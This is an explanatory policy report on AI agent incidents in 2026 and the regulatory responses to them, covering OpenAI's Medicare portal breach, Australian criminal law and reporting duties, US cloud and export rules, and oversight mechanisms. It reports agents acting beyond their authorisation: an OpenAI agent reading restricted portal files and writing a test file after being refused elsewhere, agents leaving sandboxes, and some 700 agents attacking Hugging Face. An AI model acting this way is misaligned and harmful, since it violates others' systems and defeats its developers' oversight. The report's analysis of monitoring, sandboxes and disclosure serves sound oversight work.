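OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and cut the test environment's connections to the outside. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down everything running on the research model and closely related models, but it then found another version still in light use, which it shut down on July 29. On July 25 it stopped all training of the research model and of models derived from it. It also locked away the parameters and told METR's investigators that even its own researchers could not use the model.

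This pause covered one group of models, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Another model from Astra's family, which OpenAI had trained differently from Astra in the later stages, took part in the July 19 break-in to OpenAI's own systems. By the end of September, Astra was running the company's always-on dots.

OpenAI says it will decide case by case which models may run again, under tighter limits on their network access and closer monitoring. Its August 26 report gives no date for resuming work on the research model.

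## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

About three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not notice. OpenAI found the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the July breach, and told the government in September. The damage appears to have been slight, but Australia has since promised a new regulator and is considering a new criminal offence.

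### What the agent reached

OpenAI was testing an internal model, without the usual safeguards of its public products, on research tasks that used the live internet. It had asked the agent about public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which researchers use for aggregated figures.

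OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It later described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The portal holds no individual's private or financial data, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

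It is less certain whether the agent obtained credentials, such as passwords that could open other systems. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of this. But settings files sometimes contain passwords, and the agent had read some of the portal's settings. The government's assurances have mostly been about patients' details, not credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and intelligence agency, but the investigation's findings are not public.

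Accounts also differ on what the agent did elsewhere. In September Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that its contact with three other sites, including the institute's, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. According to the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent tried to get non-public data from the institute. Few website owners would call that normal, but the attempt failed, so Marles could still be right that only public information was involved.

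In September, Information Age quoted Marles calling the impact "relatively minor", and Albanese described the portal as non-sensitive. In November, Albanese still called the direct implications minor but warned that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. The known facts support the assessment that the impact was minor, although this depended a good deal on which site the agent happened to enter. The portal ran on an old system, and the minister responsible has asked officials to move its data to a better-protected one.

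### Eighty-three days without a warning

The agent entered the portal on 19 June eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June for OpenAI in California, 17 hours behind. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date and time | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
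| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and reports to the signals directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes the incident public | 97 |

The first gap, between the incident in June and OpenAI's discovery of it, is the longest. Nobody acted on any alarm from OpenAI's systems in June, and the company found the incident only by searching back through what it called billions of evaluation and training runs. It then took 29 days to write to the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September, before the company sent the email. It is unclear whether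 Altman knew about the incident by then.

OpenAI sent its notice to an address where members of the public report security flaws. It had better ways to reach the government, since its chief executive could meet the deputy prime minister. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian Australia report that OpenAI used AI to help write the notice.

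The government also lost time. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. A weekend then passed before the cyber security team began testing whether the flaw was real. The news took nine days to reach the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, the two offices that would have had the most reason to want it quickly.

Disclosure was slow by industry standards, but not extremely so. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, counted 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first such action to disclosure was 70 days. The agency learned of the Medicare incident after 83 days, and the public after 97. Manifold could count only incidents that somebody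 eventually disclosed, so the 70-day median may understate the usual delay.

### What the Criminal Code covers

The computer offences in Australia's federal Criminal Code apply even to conduct wholly outside Australia, provided that a result of the conduct occurs in Australia. This rule applies the principle of objective territoriality, under which a state claims jurisdiction over acts completed on its territory. If the portal's server is in Australia, access to the data on it is such a result, wherever OpenAI was running the model.

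Foreign defendants have two protections. The first is a defence if the country where they acted has no corresponding offence. This would probably not help an American company, because US law also prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The second is that the Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution, so charging OpenAI would need the approval of a minister whose government also wants the company's cooperation.

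The closest offence is probably unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data under section 478.1, which carries up to two years in prison. The prosecution has to prove that a person caused the access, meant to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised. Data is "restricted" if an access control system limits who can reach it.

Much of this looks provable. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and OpenAI's staff started the agent, gave it the task and connected it to the internet. Albanese says the portal returned blocks that meant "no", which suggests that something was controlling access. A defence lawyer could dispute whether those blocks amounted to the kind of system the Code describes. Adding data counts as modifying it, so the small test file might be enough to prove modification.

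Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. Whoever set the research task presumably wanted the model to read public statistics, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend". There is no sign that anyone at the company knew about the access until weeks afterwards. Staff may have known that agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, but that general knowledge is closer to recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), which is not enough for this offence.

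The prosecution probably could not rely on the agent's own reasoning, even if the model's records contained text noting that the site had refused it, followed by a plan to get in anyway. The Code applies to people and companies, and a model is neither. The Code does attribute to a company the acts of its employees, officers and "agents", but "agent" there almost certainly means a person with legal authority to act for the company, not software.

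A prosecutor's best argument may rest on the Code's rules on corporate fault. A court can find that a company had the required intention or knowledge if it permitted the offence, even tacitly. One way to prove this is to show that the company's culture tolerated or led to the breach. By 26 May, more than three weeks before the Medicare incident, one of OpenAI's internal teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. That is some evidence of tolerance, but those agents were in a different environment, and letting a test continue after agents have left a sandbox is quite different from permitting them to enter a government's computers.

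Even a conviction might cost OpenAI very little, because a court cannot imprison a company. Under the usual conversion of prison terms into fines, a company convicted of an offence with a two-year maximum sentence can be fined up to 600 penalty units, or A$198,000 at the rate in force in June 2026.

### Why the police did not investigate

Albanese said in September that he would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. He added that there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties.

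Some press reports went further and treated the incident as lawful. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent accessed the data "without breaking any current law". The same article includes a narrower statement from the police, who told a parliamentary inquiry in writing that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

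The police explained why they did not investigate, but their statement does not establish what an investigation would have found. No court has ruled on the matter. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

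It is odd that nobody reported the intrusion to the police, because the victim was the government. A small company might not know that an agent had entered its systems, or might prefer to keep quiet, but Services Australia had a written account of the intrusion from the company responsible. Services Australia or any of the departments working on the review could have reported it.

There may be good reasons for not doing so. Lawyers might have advised that the mental elements could not be proved, or ministers might have thought a prosecution out of proportion to the harm. They might also have worried that charging a company that had come forward, however late, would discourage others from doing the same. Several Australian AI experts nevertheless called for a prosecution. Without an investigation, the public cannot judge whether a prosecution would have succeeded.

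### What Australia has decided

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with the main cyber security agencies. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, included whether existing offences and penalties were strong enough to deter such incidents and what AI companies should have to report. On 10 November Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. He did not release the report itself and suggested that national security was the reason.

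Accepting recommendations 3 and 8 commits the government only to considering changes, so it could carry out both in full without changing anything. Recommendation 3 is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and recommendation 8 is that officials should consider options for reforming the criminal law. Albanese described the recommendations more firmly than they are written, telling reporters that they "include mandatory AI company reporting", as quoted in CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

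The government made a separate and stronger announcement on the same day. It said it would legislate six duties for "frontier AI" companies, those with the most advanced models, that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
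- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt when standards and rules change.

The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without a draft bill or a start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It was already working on national AI standards before the Medicare incident became public, so the incident made existing plans more urgent and probably increased political support for them. The opposition has welcomed the announcement of new safeguards.

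| Measure | Commitment by November 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Six duties for frontier AI companies | The government will legislate them | Which companies they cover and when they start |
| A new AI safety regulator | The government will propose one that can impose "significant penalties" | The size of the penalties, and whether directors could face them |
| Incident reporting | Rapid notification is one of the six duties | The deadline, and which events companies must report |
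| Protection for companies that report | Officials will explore it | Whether it will exist, and what it will cover |
| Criminal law reform, including a "failure to prevent" offence | Officials will consider it | Whether any new offence will follow, and its terms |

### Designing a reporting rule

Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to the Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents. Their support is useful but requires nothing of them yet, since the government has not yet set the reporting deadline or the size of the penalties for missing it. OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, saying that it "should have handled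 our response better", and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry.

A legal reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within 72 hours of knowing about it, and it knew on 12 August, Services Australia would have had the email by 15 August, 57 days after the access instead of 83. The deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because a company cannot report what it has not found. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents. It also has to define when a company "knows" of an incident, or a developer could postpone the deadline by saying its inquiries were unfinished.

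The reporting threshold matters at least as much. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials found the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If an attack by some 700 agents fell below it, one agent reading health statistics almost certainly would. A rule that depends on serious harm would miss incidents like the Medicare one, which are valuable as warnings because little has yet gone wrong. Recommendation 3 avoids this by including "misaligned behaviour", meaning actions that the developer did not intend. But agents constantly do small things their developers did not intend, and a rule that covered all of them would produce more reports than the regulator could handle.

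Recommendation 4 extends reporting to near misses and suggests protecting companies that report. It bases this protection on Australia's existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what organisations tell it about cyber incidents. Companies that make timely reports can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. Piper Alderman found no mention of such protection in the government's announcement of the six duties.

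A parliamentary committee on AI has since described how it might work. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the committee's final report, which makes 46 recommendations but does not itself change any law. Under the committee's scheme, a regulator could not penalise a company based on information the company had been obliged to hand over, but it could investigate independently and impose penalties based on what it found.

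That distinction would have been hard to apply in the Medicare case. Services Australia had detected nothing before OpenAI's email. Its own server logs might have provided independent evidence, but nobody would have known to check them without the company's report. A court or regulator would have to decide whether evidence found by following a protected report is itself protected. Protecting it would give companies that report early something close to immunity, while leaving it unprotected would lead their lawyers to advise them to write as little as possible.

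The government also needs a suitable place to receive the reports. OpenAI's email sat in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and a statutory deadline would not have made anyone open it sooner. The review recommends clearer instructions for agencies on reporting and escalating such incidents.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Bot Mutiny reports that under recommendation 8, a developer could commit a crime if its AI model did something harmful that the developer had not taken reasonable precautions to prevent. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* says that no other country has passed a law imposing liability on those terms.

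Such an offence would remove most of the difficulty with section 478.1, because the prosecution would have to prove what the model did and what precautions the company neglected, but not what anyone at the company intended or knew. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, seems to have had this in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Australia already has an offence of this kind for foreign bribery. Since 2024 a company has been liable when its associates pay bribes abroad for its benefit, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent them. The AI proposal makes the lack of reasonable precautions part of the offence, so the prosecution might have to prove that the company's steps were unreasonable. That would be hard, because the evidence consists of training records, test designs and internal alerts that only the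 developer holds.

It is unclear whether the offence would have covered the Medicare incident. OpenAI connected a model without its usual safeguards to the live internet, and apparently nobody noticed for weeks that it had entered a government server. A prosecutor could argue that a reasonable developer would have limited which sites the model could reach or watched its traffic. The defence could answer that the harm was trivial, and quote Prime Minister Albanese in support. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

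The wording also places all responsibility on the developer. That suits this case, in which OpenAI built the model, chose the task and ran the agent. It fits less well when a deployer gives another company's model powerful tools and leaves it unattended. The developer may have had no practical way to prevent the harm, while the deployer, who could have prevented it, would fall outside the offence as described.

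Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The maximum fine under section 478.1 supports his point about fines, though larger fines could partly address it. Personal liability might make executives give more attention to unattended tests, but it might also make them less willing to let staff write down what went wrong.

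### Reaching a developer in California

If Australia passes all of this and another American developer's agent enters a government computer, the regulator can find the company in breach from Canberra. It will have more difficulty making the company pay or hand over its records.

No country can extradite a company. Australia could request the extradition of an individual employee, but it would need evidence against that person, and none has emerged in the Medicare case. US courts generally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so Australia would have to collect any fine from the company's assets in Australia.

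Evidence is also hard to obtain. Australia's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States lets Australian authorities send orders for data directly to American providers. But these orders may not target US persons, which the Act defines to include companies incorporated in the United States. To get OpenAI's logs without its consent, investigators would have to use mutual legal assistance, the slow formal channel between governments. The logs would have shown what the agent did and who had been watching it.

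Australia's strongest leverage is access to its market. The planned duties would bind companies "that wish to operate in Australia", and OpenAI sells its products there. Rebecca Johnson, who evaluates AI systems at the University of Sydney, told the Straits Times in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the government should tell big AI companies to follow its rules if they want to operate in the country. She also said that there is currently no federal oversight of AI models.

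This could work even for models that are never sold in Australia. The Medicare agent ran in an internal test of an internal model, so a law about products would not have covered it. The first of the six duties covers security controls at "all stages of development and deployment", which suggests that the government intends to use a company's Australian sales as a basis for regulating its laboratories elsewhere. The bill would need to make this explicit, because a company could otherwise argue that an experiment in the United States is not part of its Australian operations.

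The government may be reluctant to ban a large provider, because a ban would also cut off the Australian businesses and public bodies that depend on it, and Albanese has been trying to attract AI investment. Substantial fines are a more believable threat, and a company with customers and contracts to protect would probably pay them.

This leverage doesn't work against a developer with no business in Australia. If such a developer's agent had entered the same portal during training, Australia could have claimed jurisdiction over the act but would have had nothing to withhold. A small company might also escape because its model is not "frontier". Piper Alderman notes that the government has yet to say whether it will define that term by computing power, capability, revenue or something else. Those three criteria don't measure how much damage an agent can do with an ordinary model and an open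 internet connection.

Australia would have much firmer control if the machines were in the country. A regulator could send inspectors into a building in Sydney, and a court could order its operator to switch machines off. The committee recommends licensing large data centres and giving Australian agencies early access to frontier models trained in Australia. But a developer that found the rules too strict could train its models in another country.

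The committee wants evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems, and suggests that developers training offshore could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia could then do without its own inspectors in California, but it would need a foreign institute that had this access to OpenAI and was willing to tell the Australian government promptly when an agent had reached an Australian computer.

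## US proposals to make cloud providers identify their customers

Australia has little direct power over OpenAI because the company is American. The United States has direct power over both OpenAI and the largest cloud providers, and US officials have tried to use the providers to find out who is running powerful AI systems. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. Nearly three years later, the proposal still does not appear to bind anyone. A different rule, which took effect in November 2026, pushes data centres abroad to check who their customers are, but its purpose is to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies.

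### What Commerce proposed in 2024

The US Department of Commerce's (2024) proposal would apply to American sellers of infrastructure as a service, in which customers choose what software to run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the definition of this service covers processing, storage, networking and other fundamental computing resources, including managed services.

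Each provider would set up a Customer Identification Program, similar to the checks banks make before opening an account. It would determine which customers were foreign, verify who held or benefited from each account, and keep records. Providers would certify their programs to Commerce every year and could face civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rule (Clifford Chance, 2024). They would have a year to prepare after the rule became final (Mondaq, 2024).

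A provider would also have to tell the Commerce Department when it knew of a transaction that could lead to a foreign person training a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The Secretary of Commerce would set the technical threshold later, and Morrison Foerster warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. Reporting would depend on how well providers could recognise a training run.

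The proposal includes two ways to cut off customers and resellers. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the Secretary of Commerce could ban or set conditions on customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations* adds that a provider would have to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days if it knew or should have known that the reseller had not fixed problems the provider had found. Neither measure would be fast enough to stop agents like those that broke into Hugging Face over a weekend.

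The proposal would also have missed those agents because it concerns foreign customers and OpenAI is American. The Brazilian shop owner is foreign, but she is a customer of the developer, which rents the machines, so the cloud provider's check would find an American company. Her identity would matter only if the developer's agent service also counted as infrastructure. It might, since the agent's sandbox can run code that nobody specified in advance.

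### Where the proposal stands

The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, called for customer identification, and Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, added the training reports. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. A White House notice from March 2025 records the revocation but still lists the 2021 order among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks, so customer identification kept its legal basis.

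Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) gives April 29, 2024 as the deadline for public comments. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal since then. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. American providers may check their customers for reasons such as preventing fraud or complying with sanctions, but the proposed rule does not require them to.

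### Renting chips that a company may not buy

For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of these chips as the controls on China tightened.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A data centre that already has the chips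 needs a licence if it later starts serving such customers on that scale. One that was already serving them has 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

The rule introduces customer identification indirectly. The Bureau expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers access through an intermediary, so a data centre may need to identify its customers' customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the Bureau will presume that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip seller therefore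 has a strong reason to refuse a data centre that keeps poor records.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. WilmerHale calls the threshold low because the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings.

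Nvidia's own test is looser. The company will no longer sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rented 2,000 to a Chinese company would pass Nvidia's test but still need a licence from the Bureau.

The Bureau says it wants to control computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them. That makes the rule more relevant to agents than the 2024 training reports were. But the licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a French company could rent 10,000 chips in Ireland for unattended agents without triggering it. The rule also appears to leave out chips in the United States, because nobody exports them.

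### Does Commerce have the power to do this?

The Bureau used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Bureau supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over such rentals. WilmerHale points out that the bill has not become law, so it is unclear whether the Bureau has authority for every part of its new rule.

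The Bureau calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones and claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, when it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the Bureau's claims about past deals as significant but contestable. Because of the older advice, data centres can reasonably argue that they could not have known the rentals were illegal, though a company that depends on American chips may prefer to apply for a licence rather than test that argument in court.

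The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would remove much of the doubt about whether the Commerce Department can regulate remote access. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, where the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Because this definition does not require an export, it could cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. The bill would let Commerce write rules on remote access and issue licences, but it would not itself require providers to identify their customers.

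The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby's unofficial bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. By mid-November the Senate had not passed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence bill. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

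### The case for working through providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that governments should regulate advanced AI with the help of the companies that supply the computing. It gives these companies four roles. They can secure the systems they host, for example by protecting a model's parameters from theft, and keep records of how much computing each customer uses. They can also verify what customers claim about their work and enforce rules by refusing or ending service.

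Verification can be simple for a large training run. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model with fewer than 10^24 operations, but its cloud provider's bills show that it rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a common precision. If training used 40% of that capacity, the total would be 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds, or about 10^25 operations. The regulator would have good reason to ask what the other 90% was for, and the provider would not have needed to read any of the developer's code or data.

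The argument works best for customers like this one. Few companies can pay for 10,000 chips, the provider has to plan for them well in advance, and the run lasts long enough for someone to ask questions. A provider also has more ways to act than a foreign government, since it can suspend an account without going to court. At Alibaba, the cloud firewall flagged ROME before the developer had checked its training logs.

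### What could go wrong

These proposals raise serious privacy concerns. A list of every foreigner who rents an American server would include journalists and political exiles as well as criminals, and a government or a hacker could misuse it. Monitoring what people do with a model is even more intrusive. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training*, a study of rules for AI systems in use, that checking individual queries directly affects users' privacy, while checking a training run does not.

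The cost of an identity check also matters more for small accounts than for large ones. A $2 check would be negligible for a company spending millions on training, but it is more than a third of the $5.70 that Google charges to host a small agent for 30 days. A provider that had to examine documents by hand could not keep sign-up fully automatic.

The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers and the foreign companies that resell their services, so customers could also have avoided it by renting from an unrelated provider in another country. The growth of data centres in Southeast Asia suggests that companies will rent abroad when enough is at stake. Export controls are harder to avoid because they apply to American chips even in other companies' data centres, but they would not cover a cluster with no American technology. Agreements between governments would help if enough of the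 countries that host data centres joined.

Resellers can also keep a provider from knowing who its customers are. For example, a provider in Virginia might sell capacity to a firm in Singapore, which rents it to the customer who runs the agent. The provider can verify the Singapore firm's identity and still not know who that customer is. The 2024 proposal would have required the reseller to check its own customers and the provider to act if those checks were inadequate, which would have made the provider a kind of inspector of a business in another country.

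An identity check can't identify an attacker who uses a stolen account, because the account is in its real owner's name. Even if Modal had perfectly identified its customers before the attack on Hugging Face, its records would have led investigators to another victim, the customer whose sandbox the agents had taken over. Investigators would still have needed Modal's network logs to find out who had broken in.

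Finally, some people need no cloud provider, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run an agent at home or in an office. Ansari cites researchers who argue that capable open-weight models make control through large providers partly obsolete. "Partly" seems right for now, since the largest of these models still need expensive servers, which most people would have to rent. Commerce has dropped an export category for model parameters in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced.

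In the incidents at Alibaba, Hugging Face and Medicare, whoever supplied the agent's computing already knew the company behind it well. Customer identification might have helped a victim learn sooner whose agent was involved, if someone could trace the traffic to the right account, but it would have done little to prevent the intrusion.

### Why training thresholds miss agents

Most existing rules on computing power are based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The revoked American order required reports for training above 10^26 operations. Ansari finds that neither addresses inference.

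A rough calculation shows how far below these thresholds a single agent falls. It rests on three assumptions:

- The model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (its "active" parameters).
- Each active parameter needs two operations per token, a common rule of thumb that leaves out some of the cost of handling long texts.
- The agent reads and writes 100 million tokens a day, with no savings from caching.

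Each token then takes 2 × 10^11 operations. An agent uses 2 × 10^19 operations in a day and about 7 × 10^21 in a year. One agent would take about 14,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, while 14,000 agents running together would take about a year.

The agent in this calculation is very busy. The half-hourly agent whose costs appeared earlier handled about 2.5 million tokens a day, one-fortieth as many, and about 550,000 such agents would have to run for a year to reach 10^26 operations. Anthropic reports running about 30,000 agents at once. If each were as busy as the agent in the calculation, together they would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations a year, twice the US threshold, but they would not trigger it because none of that computing is training.

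Agents can do harm with far less computing than that. On the same assumptions, the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face would have used about 4 × 10^22 operations in three days, roughly 1/2,400 of the threshold. The Medicare intrusion needed only one agent and about an hour.

Training thresholds can also miss capable models. Ansari describes how developers can make up for less training by having a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. In his illustration, these methods let a model trained with 10^24 operations perform at a level that would otherwise require 10^26. Developers can also fine-tune or combine existing models, which takes far less new training. Regulators can still use a threshold to decide which developers to look at first, but they can't use it to find out what those developers' agents are currently doing.

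The November export rule counts computing capacity whatever its use, but its threshold is also far above what one agent uses. The threshold allows about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at the same precision as before. At 40% of capacity, which is generous for inference, that would support about 1,300 of the busy agents. A foreign data centre could run several hundred of them for a Chinese company without this licence.

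### Rules that could work on one agent

Ansari lists 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and rates how ready each one is. He rates 15 as "currently deployable", meaning that at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. The rating does not mean the mechanism would satisfy a regulator. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

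Some of the other five are of little use for a single agent. Monitoring electricity use is speculative even in general, and one agent would barely affect a data centre's power consumption. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output need years more research. The mechanisms in the table are all among the 15, and none requires a large agent.

| Mechanism | Use with a single agent | Main weakness |
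|---|---|---|
| Account identity and request logs | Connect an action to a customer | A stolen account points to the wrong person |
| Token counts | Show that an agent is busy at all hours | They do not reveal its purpose |
| Rate limits | Slow the agent down | A user can spread the work over several accounts |
| Limits on region | Keep inference inside or outside a country | The agent can still act on computers elsewhere |
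| Tool permissions and sandboxes | Block an action before it happens | Whoever controls the software can remove them |
| Off switch | Suspend a running agent | Somebody has to know which one to suspend |

Tool permissions look the most useful because they apply to what the agent does. A rule could limit unattended agents to an approved list of websites, and it would work as well for 30,000 agents as for one. Such a list would probably have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, though it would also have made research on the open internet much harder. Rate limits are weaker, for the same reason that caps on token spending are.

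Request logs are useful only until they are deleted. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion, so if the agent had belonged to an ordinary customer, the default logs might already have been deleted. A minimum retention period would be a modest rule with a clear benefit, but providers would have to keep a great deal of private text for longer.

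Cloud providers cannot operate all of these controls. A company that hosts a model can count its tokens, log its requests and check its tool calls. A company that only rents out the machines generally can't do this, but it can identify the account, limit or record network traffic, and switch the machines off. A sensible rule would therefore give each role different duties, even when one company does both. Account records would show only which customer was responsible, so telling that customer's agents apart would require a separate identity for each agent.

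Ansari judges that the mechanisms are ready only when the deployer is cooperative and the user has low to medium skill, and he finds none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, but controls outside the model, such as a sandbox or an account suspension, can remain in place.

### Does cloud-only hosting keep a supplier in control?

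When a government deploys a model, the supplier may try to keep control by hosting it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, on its contract with the US defence department, describes "a cloud-only deployment, with a safety stack that we run". OpenAI says it is not supplying models without safety training or with the "guardrails off", and is not putting models on edge devices (hardware in the field), where they might be used in autonomous lethal weapons. It says the arrangement will let it verify independently that the department does not cross agreed red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs.

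Hosting a model lets OpenAI change the filters, inspect records if the contract allows it, or withdraw access. A copy on a drone keeps working after the supplier objects, and the supplier may never learn what it did. How much control OpenAI has over a hosted model in practice depends partly on who operates the machines and whether its staff may see classified requests. "Independently" here means independently of the department, not that anyone outside OpenAI checks.

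Providers that have these powers may also fail to use them in time. OpenAI hosted the agents that broke into Hugging Face but took more than a week to find out. Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some legitimate ones, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack. In a military setting, the same request to identify vehicles in a photograph might serve a rescue or an air strike.

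A more basic objection is that a hosted model can shape decisions that other people and machines carry out elsewhere. Suppose an analyst sends satellite images to the model and asks which vehicles are most likely to be missile launchers. The model returns a list of ten, and an officer copies it into a separate system that assigns targets to drones. The model runs only in the cloud, not on any weapon, but its output has helped determine what the drones attack. The officer would still have the list if OpenAI withdrew access an hour later.

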